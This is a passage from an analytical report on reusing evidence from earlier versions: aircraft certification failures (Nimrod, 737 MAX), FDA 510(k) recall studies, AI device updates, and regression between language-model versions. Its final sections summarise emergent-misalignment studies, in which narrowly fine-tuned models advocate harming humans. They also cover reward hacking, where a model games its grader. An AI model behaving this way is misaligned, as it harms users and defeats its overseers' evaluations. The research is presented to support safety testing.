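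Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking the right question about modifications might have been enough, but the review gives reason for doubt. It found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the review's verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". In *Piper 25* (2013), a speech on the UK Judiciary's website, Haddon-Cave said that the exercise produced a large amount of paper saying the aircraft was safe. People who already believe that will probably answer a question about modifications by writing "none relevant". The question helps only if they must list the modifications and explain how each one affects the fuel and the hot pipes.

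### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

The MAX had larger engines in a different position. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep its handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS was also the most dangerous difference between the MAX and those earlier aircraft. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had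 two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), MCAS used only one, and that sensor's failure triggered MCAS in both crashes.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, gives the most detailed account of how the old evidence came to cover MCAS. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. The first MAX version worked only at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not revise the safety assessment. The FAA certified the aircraft with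 Revision E of the MCAS software, but the reviewers found no documented safety analysis of any version after Revision C, which covered only high speeds.

The sensor went unexamined for a different reason. The rules required Boeing to examine each change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack system was the same as on the previous generation, the 737 NG, and MCAS didn't change how it worked. But MCAS made a faulty reading much more dangerous, because the reading could now move the stabilizer. Some members of the review therefore recommended that applicants also examine the "areas affecting a change". The four categories that the FAA's committee later proposed may leave the same gap, because a manufacturer could argue that the sensor's working conditions hadn't changed.

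Boeing's failure analysis for angle-of-attack sensors examined one worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives false readings. That case was already catastrophic before MCAS, so Boeing didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. The reviewers thought that this hid the hazard posed by a single faulty sensor. Boeing's reasoning resembles an a fortiori argument, but two simultaneous sensor failures are worse only in severity. A single failure is much more likely, and with MCAS it could also lead to a crash.

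Boeing also reused assumptions about pilots. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing thought a crew could easily correct that much movement. It also assumed that the crew would fully correct the trim after each activation, so repeated activations would be no worse than one.

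The reviewers found no studies to support the four-second assumption. The three-second allowance goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and a NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. A false sensor reading also sets off other alarms that can distract the crew. Boeing had reused its assumptions about crews and faulty sensors from earlier programmes without formally validating them. They could have been tested in a simulator with ordinary airline pilots who didn't know that a sensor was about to fail, but Boeing and the FAA relied on much more experienced test and evaluation pilots.

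The FAA rightly asked whether the combined effect of all the cockpit and system changes since the 737 NG meant that pilots needed more training than the modest programme Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that no earlier project of this kind had set a precedent for counting cumulative effects, and that the FAA's guidance didn't require it. The FAA accepted this in January 2016, although Boeing had argued from precedent without addressing whether pilots could cope with the changes.

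The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for changed products. They found that these rules worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human factors. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative. The guidance on when a change is big enough to need a new certificate focused on large structural changes, so new software or a new role for the crew wouldn't have counted. The reviewers recommended evaluating every change at the level of the whole aircraft, and treating the whole aircraft as affected until the applicant shows otherwise.

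The House committee went further, arguing that two deadly crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed regulatory system. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The technical review is the better guide to how the comparison with older aircraft failed, although its recommendations are those of individual members and its access to some information was restricted.

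### How often does reuse fail?

Investigations like these are good at establishing how a particular failure happened, though some had much better evidence than others. The Ariane board had both guidance units and the contents of their memories, and could reproduce the failure in simulation. Enemy forces cut short the Nimrod investigators' work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so Leveson and Turner had to work from publicly available documents.

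The investigations don't establish how often reuse fails. Four failures would be a rate of 4% in 100 cases of reuse, but 0.004% in 100,000. Nobody knows the number of cases, because boards of inquiry don't investigate reused parts, such as guidance units, that work.

The same gap makes it hard to say which omissions cause accidents. In all four cases somebody skipped a test that now looks obvious. If 80% of successful projects also skipped a similar test, four projects chosen at random would all have skipped it about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the four omissions would be weak evidence that skipping it raises the risk. The physical explanation of each accident is much stronger evidence, because it shows how the omission let the fault through. A developer still can't use it to estimate how much safer the test would make the next project.

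Reuse has often succeeded. The inertial reference system whose failure destroyed Ariane 5 had never failed in this way on Ariane 4, where its designers' assumptions held. The reviewers of the 737 MAX had no concerns about how MCAS behaved at high speed, which is how the tanker used it, as long as nothing failed. The letter accompanying their findings gives broader figures: airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. Derivative models such as the 737 NG flew many of those flights, so reuse under the certification rules can't usually have been disastrous. But the figures don't separate derivatives from new designs, so they can't show which are safer.

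Calculating a failure rate requires a list of all products approved by comparison, including those that never caused trouble. Medical device regulators come closest to having such a list because they record clearances as well as recalls.

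## Recall studies of medical devices cleared by equivalence

The FDA publishes lists of the devices it clears and the devices that companies recall, so researchers can count how many devices cleared by comparison are later recalled. More than 3,000 devices a year reach the American market through 510(k), each by comparison with a predicate. In a recall, the manufacturer corrects a faulty device or removes it from the market. Class I recalls, the most serious, involve faults with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and Class II recalls involve moderate risks.

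### Two studies of recalled predicates

A manufacturer may compare its new device with a predicate that has had a Class I recall. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate had 6.40 times the risk of a Class I recall of matched controls (95% interval 3.59 to 11.40).

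The 44.1% figure is weak evidence by itself because the researchers started from devices that had gone wrong. If 44% of trouble-free devices also had recalled predicates, the figure would show no association. The ratio of 6.40 is more informative because it is based on a comparison group. Its confidence interval is wide, but even the lower end is more than a tripling of risk.

In a larger study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 4,007 (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. The researchers estimated how the chance of a recall varied with the predicates a device cited.

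| Predicates cited | Change in chance of recall (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more ongoing recalls among them, compared with none | +9.31 | +2.84 to +15.77 |
| One standard deviation more predicates | +1.25 | +0.62 to +1.87 |
| Newest predicate older by one standard deviation | −0.78 | −1.29 to −0.30 |

The first effect is large but concerns few devices. Only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if the predicates' recalls caused the whole increase, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 device recalls. Banning such predicates could protect some patients but would hardly change the total number of recalls.

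A University of Minnesota summary of the research suggests that devices cleared using several predicates may be riskier because each new combination of features can behave unexpectedly. The number of predicates may also just reflect how complicated the device is.

In the data, devices compared with older predicates were less risky. This is harder to square with simple drift, because a device has probably changed more from a ten-year-old predicate than from last year's model. A likely reason is that an older predicate has had more time for its faults to appear, so the comparison draws on a longer operating record. Old predicates may also be common in slow-moving fields where little goes wrong. But the age of the immediate predicate doesn't show how many earlier comparisons lie behind it, so the result can't rule out drift along the whole chain.

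According to MedTech Dive, Kadakia and colleagues called for stronger safeguards on the choice of predicates, while Everhart and colleagues wrote that regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the requirements.

### What a recall rate measures

Some kinds of device are much riskier than others, and a new device is usually the same kind as its predicate. Devices with recalled predicates can therefore be recalled much more often than others, even if the predicate's record makes no difference among devices of the same kind. Suppose 5% of devices belong to a risky type with a 10% chance of recall, and the other 95% have a 0.1% chance. Most recalled predicates would belong to the risky type, and so would the devices compared with them. Devices with a recalled predicate would have a recall rate of about 8.4%, against 0.55% for the rest, a ratio of about 15.

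Kadakia and colleagues used matched controls to reduce this problem, but matching removes only the differences that researchers match on. A company with poor quality control, for instance, may have recalls on both its old and its new products. Recall rates seem to differ between types of device. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that companies had recalled 6.2% of the plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023. Everhart and colleagues found a recall rate of 11.4% among devices of all types, though over a different period.

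The same problem affects comparisons between 510(k) and premarket approval, the full review that the FDA reserves for high-risk devices. Critics have often cited a count by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues, which *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* summarises. Of 113 recalls in the most serious category between 2005 and 2009, 80 (71%) concerned devices cleared through 510(k). But about 98% of the devices that the FDA reviews before sale are cleared that way, so 71% is less than their share. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This is presumably because the devices sent for full review are riskier to begin with.

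A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault. A company that has just recalled one device will probably inspect similar ones, so their faults are more likely to be found. A faulty device that nobody inspects can go without a recall. *Before and After Market Testing Rare for Cardiovascular Devices* reports that only 19.1% of cardiovascular devices with Class I recalls had undergone clinical testing before sale, and that the FDA had not required postmarket surveillance for any of the recalled devices cleared through 510(k). Without the same figures for devices that were not recalled, nobody can tell whether the missing tests made a difference. But the lack of surveillance suggests that recall rates understate the harm.

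Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised two further objections in an interview with Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*. Companies correct their products all the time, and many of these corrections count as recalls, so he would worry only about Class I recalls. This objection weakens the larger study much more than the one by Kadakia and colleagues, who counted only those. Henry also said that a manufacturer may have fixed the fault before anyone used the device as a predicate. That is a fair point about any single device, but if fixes usually worked, descendants of recalled predicates should do about as well as their matched controls.

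Identifying predicates is another weak point. Everhart and colleagues used an algorithm to extract predicates from the text of public documents, and critics disputed its reliability. Some documents give only a trade name, which may cover several versions of a product. Others list reference devices, which support a technological comparison but are not predicates. Random mistakes would usually make an association look weaker than it is. Mistakes that are more common for certain companies or types of device could bias the estimate in either direction.

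### Tracing the ancestors

Both 2023 studies looked only one generation back or forward. A member of Kadakia's team told the Yale Daily News (2023) that it would be interesting to look at "the children of children of recalled predicates". Studies that trace longer chains mostly describe them and don't measure whether devices further down have more recalls.

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Surgeons implant these meshes to support weakened tissue. A typical mesh cited one predicate, which had predicates of its own, and so on. The median mesh had 33 different ancestors over an average of seven generations, and one had 165.

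Of the 74 meshes with known ancestry, 52 (70%) led back to a product sold before 1976, when Congress first required devices to meet standards of safety and effectiveness. They led back to only six such products, one of which, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. If engineers were 95% sure that an original mesh was safe and 90% sure of each of seven successive comparisons, they could guarantee only 25% confidence that the last mesh was safe. But nobody had formally assessed the six original meshes, so even the 95% would have to come from their long record in use. The researchers acknowledge that many patients have benefited from meshes.

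The 400 ancestors included three meshes that companies had recalled because flaws in design or material caused serious, irreversible injuries. Twelve of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of these three, and five descended from all of them. Zargar and Carr did not check whether the twelve had the same flaws. A new mesh might have copied the shape of a recalled one but used a different material, so the share that inherited a flaw is probably lower than 16%.

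The three meshes had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, so other manufacturers had time to use them as predicates. A ban on recalled predicates would not have stopped those clearances. To address them, the FDA would have to reopen the clearances of descendant devices whenever a predicate turns out to be dangerous, much as a safety board should reopen approvals when it withdraws a baseline. Henry recommends the weaker measure of having manufacturers monitor their predicates, and the earlier devices those were based on, as part of their own surveillance after sale.

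The necessary records are often missing. Of the eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each, six had no public summary and none had public clinical data. Robles (2021), in *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, tried to trace all 532 orthopaedic devices that the FDA cleared in 2020. Following their predicates back three steps led to over 17,000 citations of about 3,400 different devices. Robles could identify every direct predicate for 99% of the 532, but could trace only 34% completely through three steps and 9% through four. A manufacturer relying on public documents usually can't find out how far its predicate is from the last device that anyone fully assessed.

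Metal-on-metal hip implants, whose ancestry Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced in 2013, are a special case. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, explains that some of these hips belonged to Class III, the highest-risk class, which Congress had meant for full review. The FDA was slow to call for full applications, so these hips reached the market through 510(k) for decades. Shapiro calls this a transitional problem that has no bearing on the procedure's value for moderate-risk devices. He is right that the hips should have had full review, but the easier route also made the long delay possible.

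### The Penumbra JET 7

Chains within a single company's products are easier to follow. Penumbra, a California company, makes catheters for removing clots after a stroke. Schneider (2021), in *Experts*, summarises a review by Harlan Krumholz and colleagues of how one of them, the JET 7, reached patients.

In 2007 the FDA cleared the original Penumbra System as equivalent to the Merci Retriever, which had come to market by comparison with an earlier device. Penumbra's main trial had 125 participants and no control group. Over the next decade the FDA cleared 12 Penumbra devices with earlier versions as predicates. One of the 12 clearances cited new clinical data, six cited new animal data, and the rest cited only bench tests and tests of the materials' compatibility with the body. The JET 7's clearance relied on a literature review and existing animal data. Penumbra recalled the JET 7 with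 "Xtra Flex" technology in December 2020, just over a year after its clearance. By then there had been more than 200 reports of adverse events, including 14 deaths.

Krumholz and colleagues call this "device creep", similar to the biocreep that worries drug regulators. In their account, the changes to the catheter looked harmless in bench tests but raised safety concerns in patients. This is good evidence that bench tests can miss an important difference. It is weaker evidence of drift, because a single bad change in the last step could have caused the same problem. Showing drift would require comparing the JET 7 with the 2007 system and finding that several of the steps between them had each added risk. The 200 reports can't be converted to a rate without the number of procedures, and voluntary reporting probably missed many events. The problem became widely known only after activist investors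 publicised the reports.

### Arguments over the pathway

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that the FDA had asked to review the procedure, concluded that substantial equivalence cannot ensure that devices are safe and effective, and recommended ending the procedure. It argued in part that a new device that matches its predicate is only as safe as the predicate, and many predicates were never independently assessed.

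Shapiro, a lawyer whose firm works on FDA matters, answers with the history of 510(k). In 1976 Congress expected the FDA to write performance standards for moderate-risk devices and to give new types of device full review, with 510(k) as a temporary measure. But the FDA took 14 years just to classify existing devices and wrote very few standards. Officials turned 510(k) into a workable procedure, and Congress ratified it in 1990. Congress also confirmed that the FDA could demand clinical data when a comparison needed them, and it ended the requirement that every chain lead back to a device from before 1976. Shapiro thinks this last change freed manufacturers from old technology. It also removed the only reference point that all the chains had shared, although those older devices had been poorly assessed.

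In fiscal 2013 the FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals, so requiring approval for every cleared device would have multiplied the number of full reviews by more than 60. This is a strong argument that full review of every device would be impractical, but it doesn't show that every comparison the FDA accepts is sound. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that over half of the devices authorised in 2024 through the agency's breakthrough devices programme went through 510(k). A device can be a medical breakthrough and still resemble an older one technically, but reviewers should look harder at a claim that a device is both.

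The FDA responded to the 2023 studies by noting that there had been fewer than 150 Class I recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the procedure (Herper 2023, *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). That is about 1 in 800, which suggests that clearance by comparison usually works, or at least rarely ends in a Class I recall. But an average over all devices doesn't show the risk for devices with recalled predicates. In Kadakia's data, almost half of the recalled devices that served as predicates had a descendant with a Class I recall of its own. Zuckerman similarly told Herper that the problem was relatively easy to identify.

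Kadakia told Vermont Public (2023) that manufacturers continued to cite a Biomet shoulder implant when claiming equivalence for new devices, even after its Class I recall in February 2017 and three later Class II recalls. A 2012 bill to reform the clearance process failed.

The FDA's 2023 draft guidance encourages manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls. It sensibly ignores recalls for faults in packaging or sterilisation, which a new device wouldn't inherit. But it is a modest response, because FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers even in its final form, so a company could still use such a predicate. The agency could also use recall data in its own reviews. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024) predicts recalls from features of an application, such as the number of Class I recalls among its predicates and how unevenly recalls are spread among them, to help reviewers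 decide which applications need more scrutiny. Such a model could be useful even if recalled predicates don't cause later recalls, since reviewers only need to know which devices are more likely to be recalled.

Requiring more reviews of each change wouldn't necessarily remove the risk. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* examined products with premarket approval, whose manufacturers file a supplement when they modify a device. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The modifications may have caused some of those recalls, but manufacturers also modify products that already have problems.

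### Devices that use AI

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,247 by August 2025 (Healthcare Brew, 2025), and most of them were authorised by comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 159 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 went through this pathway, known as 510(k). Their predicates had a median age of 2.2 years, so most had short operating records. Of the 141 different predicates, 50 did not use AI.

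*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found much the same for clearances from 2019 to 2021, when more than a third of the AI devices came directly from non-AI predicates. It also found that the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology. For example, a 2026 survey of intensive care products, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, describes three whose predicates were intended for conditions, parts of the body and types of image different from their own. A product and its predicate may share a general intended use, such as helping radiologists set priorities, but a program's accuracy on one condition is poor evidence of its accuracy on another.

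Recalls of AI devices look uncommon so far. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalls among 903 devices (4.8%), a median of 1.2 years after authorisation, but many of the devices are too new for that count to mean much. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls clustered soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. It suggested making clearances lapse unless manufacturers supply confirming data. The effect of clinical testing is uncertain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical device was 3.69% with a clinical study and 4.91% without one, and the intervals around the two estimates overlapped almost entirely.

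Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read the FDA's summaries for nearly all the listed devices, then estimated what predicted a device's first adverse event report. Devices whose main predicate had a recall had 6.49 times the hazard of a report (95% interval 3.40 to 12), which is close to Kadakia's ratio for a different outcome. The hazard was 9.19 times as high for devices whose main predicate had adverse event reports.

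Li and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and the results for software changes support that caution. Changes to a device's software or algorithm were associated with 3.84 times the hazard of a hardware report but hardly any increase in the hazard of a software report (1.16, with an interval from 0.58 to 2.30). If the changes were causing the problems, software reports should have risen too. The association may instead reflect large, complicated machines such as scanners, which have many parts that can fail and many users to report failures. The language model also made mistakes, agreeing with human readers 98% of the time about the main predicate but only 70% of the time about whether the intended use had changed.

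### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

An AI model's developer can retrain it whenever new data arrive, but traditionally the FDA locked a model on approval and required a new submission for a significant change. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, examined 416 AI devices and found updates to 101 of them. Manufacturers reported retraining only six on new data. They much more often added a task, as with a program for detecting wrist fractures that later covered ankles and elbows. The researchers counted only updates that went through a new clearance, so they would have missed any retraining that a manufacturer considered too minor to submit.

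Wu and colleagues then tested the effect of retraining on models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They trained a model at each of three hospitals and retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from one of the others. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Original hospital | Hospital that supplied the new data | Score at the new hospital, before and after | Score at the original hospital, before and after |
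|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

Every update improved performance at the new hospital but reduced it at the old one, and in five of the six cases the loss was larger than the gain. The researchers used a simple method, adjusting all the weights for a fixed number of steps on the new hospital's data alone. A careful developer would probably mix in the old data and lose less performance at the old hospital. The experiment still shows that modest retraining can make the original evidence useless for the original patients.

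A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe such updates in its first application and then make them without another submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in 2024. Li and colleagues (February 2026) list it alongside a 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life. Adoption has been slow, with plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. A plan resembles the buffer for extra training in an AI model's safety case, except that it can limit the kind of change as well as the amount. The company with the AI assistant could have used one for its extra weeks of programming practice, but probably not for the terminal, which changes what the product does.

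The value of a plan depends on the tests it requires after each update. Under a plan that required tests only at the new hospital, all six updates in Wu's experiment would have counted as improvements. Also requiring tests at the old hospital, with a tolerance of 0.05, would have blocked all six.

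## Experiments on small changes to AI models

In one of the six lung X-ray updates, the gain at the new hospital was larger than the loss at the old one, so the average over the two hospitals rose even though the model got worse for patients at the old hospital. The average score on a single test can also rise while the model gets worse on some of the questions.

### Equal scores, different errors

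Two versions of a model that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly may fail the same 100 questions or two entirely different sets of 100. If their errors were independent, the new version would fail about 90 of the questions that the old one got right.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call these losses negative flips. They describe two copies of one image classifier that differ only in their random starting weights. Each copy labels 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two differ on 10.4% of the images. If gains and losses are equal, replacing one copy with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of images.

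In safety testing, a negative flip is an input that the old version handled safely and the new one does not. The strongest argument that the new version is "no worse" requires that there be no negative flips. If versions 3 and 3.1 each refuse 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, version 3.1 could still obey up to 50 requests that version 3 refused.

Studies of language models have mostly counted flips on questions with a right answer. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of small open models (7 to 9 billion weights) from successive releases. They count flips as a share of the questions the old model got right, which gives higher figures than Yan's, which are a share of all questions. The table shows two of their six benchmarks, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and a set of mathematics problems.

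| Update | Knowledge: change in score (points) | Knowledge: negative flips | Mathematics: change in score (points) | Mathematics: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +7.5 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +23.6 | 20.0% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +1.8 | 55.2% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +19.6 | 6.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +32.0 | 17.7% |

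The change in score is a poor guide to the number of flips. The Mistral update gained 1.8 points on both tests, but it got wrong 28% of the questions the old model had answered correctly on one test and 55% on the other. Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that would predict flips, such as the new model's confidence or how far its output probabilities had moved. No signal worked best on every kind of task or for every update. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, accuracy clearly improved in only one of three trials.

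Sheng and Lu recorded one answer per question from each model. A model that gets a question right half the time can seem to flip by chance, so other researchers repeat each question. In *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), four small models answered 2,000 questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the score rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. However, "reliably" required a difference of only at least two right answers in ten, which would occur by chance about 50% of the time on a question that both versions answer correctly half the time. For the other pair, Qwen 2.5 and 3, the number of questions that got worse was within what chance could produce.

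*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) used a much stricter method. It asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a change only if it was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. When the version labels were shuffled 1,000 times to test for chance results, the method almost never found a change. With the real labels, all nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six comparisons where the overall score rose, performance got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. A single run of each model would have caught only 87 of the 202 reliable losses.

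Results on 54% to 80% of the questions were practically equivalent, depending on the comparison, and Xu and Wu had chosen benchmarks on which change was possible. They screened out several popular tests because too few questions had mixed results, with models neither always right nor always wrong. On one of these tests, only 2 of 30 sampled questions had mixed results, so almost any two of these models would look alike on it.

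Some of the losses were also about format. On a test of following instructions, the newest model scored 3.9 points lower than its predecessor under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marker ignored surface formatting. Whether the two versions are similar therefore depends partly on who or what uses the answers, since this change would cause problems for a program that reads the output, while a person might not notice it.

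Developers can train a new model to make fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on images that the old model had labelled correctly. The share of flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the error rate hardly changed. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for language models with an adapter, a small trained add-on. The company could use this approach to preserve version 3's refusals. That would give it a reason to expect similar behaviour, but it would still have to test requests that the training did not include.

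### Emergent misalignment

A small change can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small set of programs with security holes. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, and some of its answers advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

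The original study included a control model that was fine-tuned in the same way on secure code and did not become misaligned. This matters for carry-over arguments because both training sets consist of ordinary programming requests with working answers, so a reviewer who knew only that the developer had added "several thousand coding examples" could not tell which model was dangerous.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect on GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model completed this with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Another AI model scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower each model scored after training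 on insecure code than after training on secure code, in two runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34, not significant | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 |
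| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), so tests on a smaller copy could miss the problem in the full model. Three more models showed the effect in only one run, even though both runs used the same data and settings. So a developer who repeats a training recipe that once produced a safe model can't assume that the second model is safe too.

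The effect also depends on the kind of data. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, another group found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning it on insecure code, but a misalignment rate of about 42% after fine-tuning it on medical data. Other studies have produced misalignment with examples that look harmless individually, such as aesthetic preferences. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by tricking the grader instead of doing the task, can also lead to misalignment. This finding is the most relevant to version 3.1, which had weeks of practice on programming tasks. The reviewers should ask how the company graded those tasks and whether the model found ways to pass the tests without writing correct programs.

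Schreiber and Goldstein think that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. They saved checkpoints throughout a 40-step training run. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8, when its alignment score was still close to its twin's. The score then dropped sharply. Across the seven cases of misalignment, stopping early kept 93% of the skill on average.

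A developer also can't use a model's improvement in skill to judge how much the model has changed. Between steps 8 and 40, the skill barely grew but the alignment score collapsed, so a safety test at step 8 would have been misleading evidence about the final model.

Early stopping is a less certain remedy than it sounds. Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if its score did not differ significantly from its twin's. But in their results a gap of 0.99 points on a ten-point scale was not significant for Llama-3.1-70B, so a checkpoint could pass this test despite a substantial loss. A non-inferiority test with a fixed tolerance would have been stricter. When they also tried adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one, even though its propensity to cause harm without such prompts had stayed low.

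Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used broader controls. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. Their 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and help with dangerous weapons. They left out items on the subject of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice has not generalised if it only gives more bad medical advice.

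Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a great deal in which of the eight behaviours had got worse, yet they would count as equally safe on a single score. Misalignment in the controls stayed close to zero, which is good evidence that the harmful answers in the training data caused the change, rather than the extra training itself. But Domingues and colleagues ran each combination once, with one random seed, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that a second run might have given different answers for some models.

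### Why narrow training might spread

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) offers the best-known explanation. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad examples then strengthens the malicious characters, and their behaviour appears on every subject. Wang and colleagues found several internal patterns that correspond to such characters, of which a "toxic persona" pattern controlled the misalignment most strongly.

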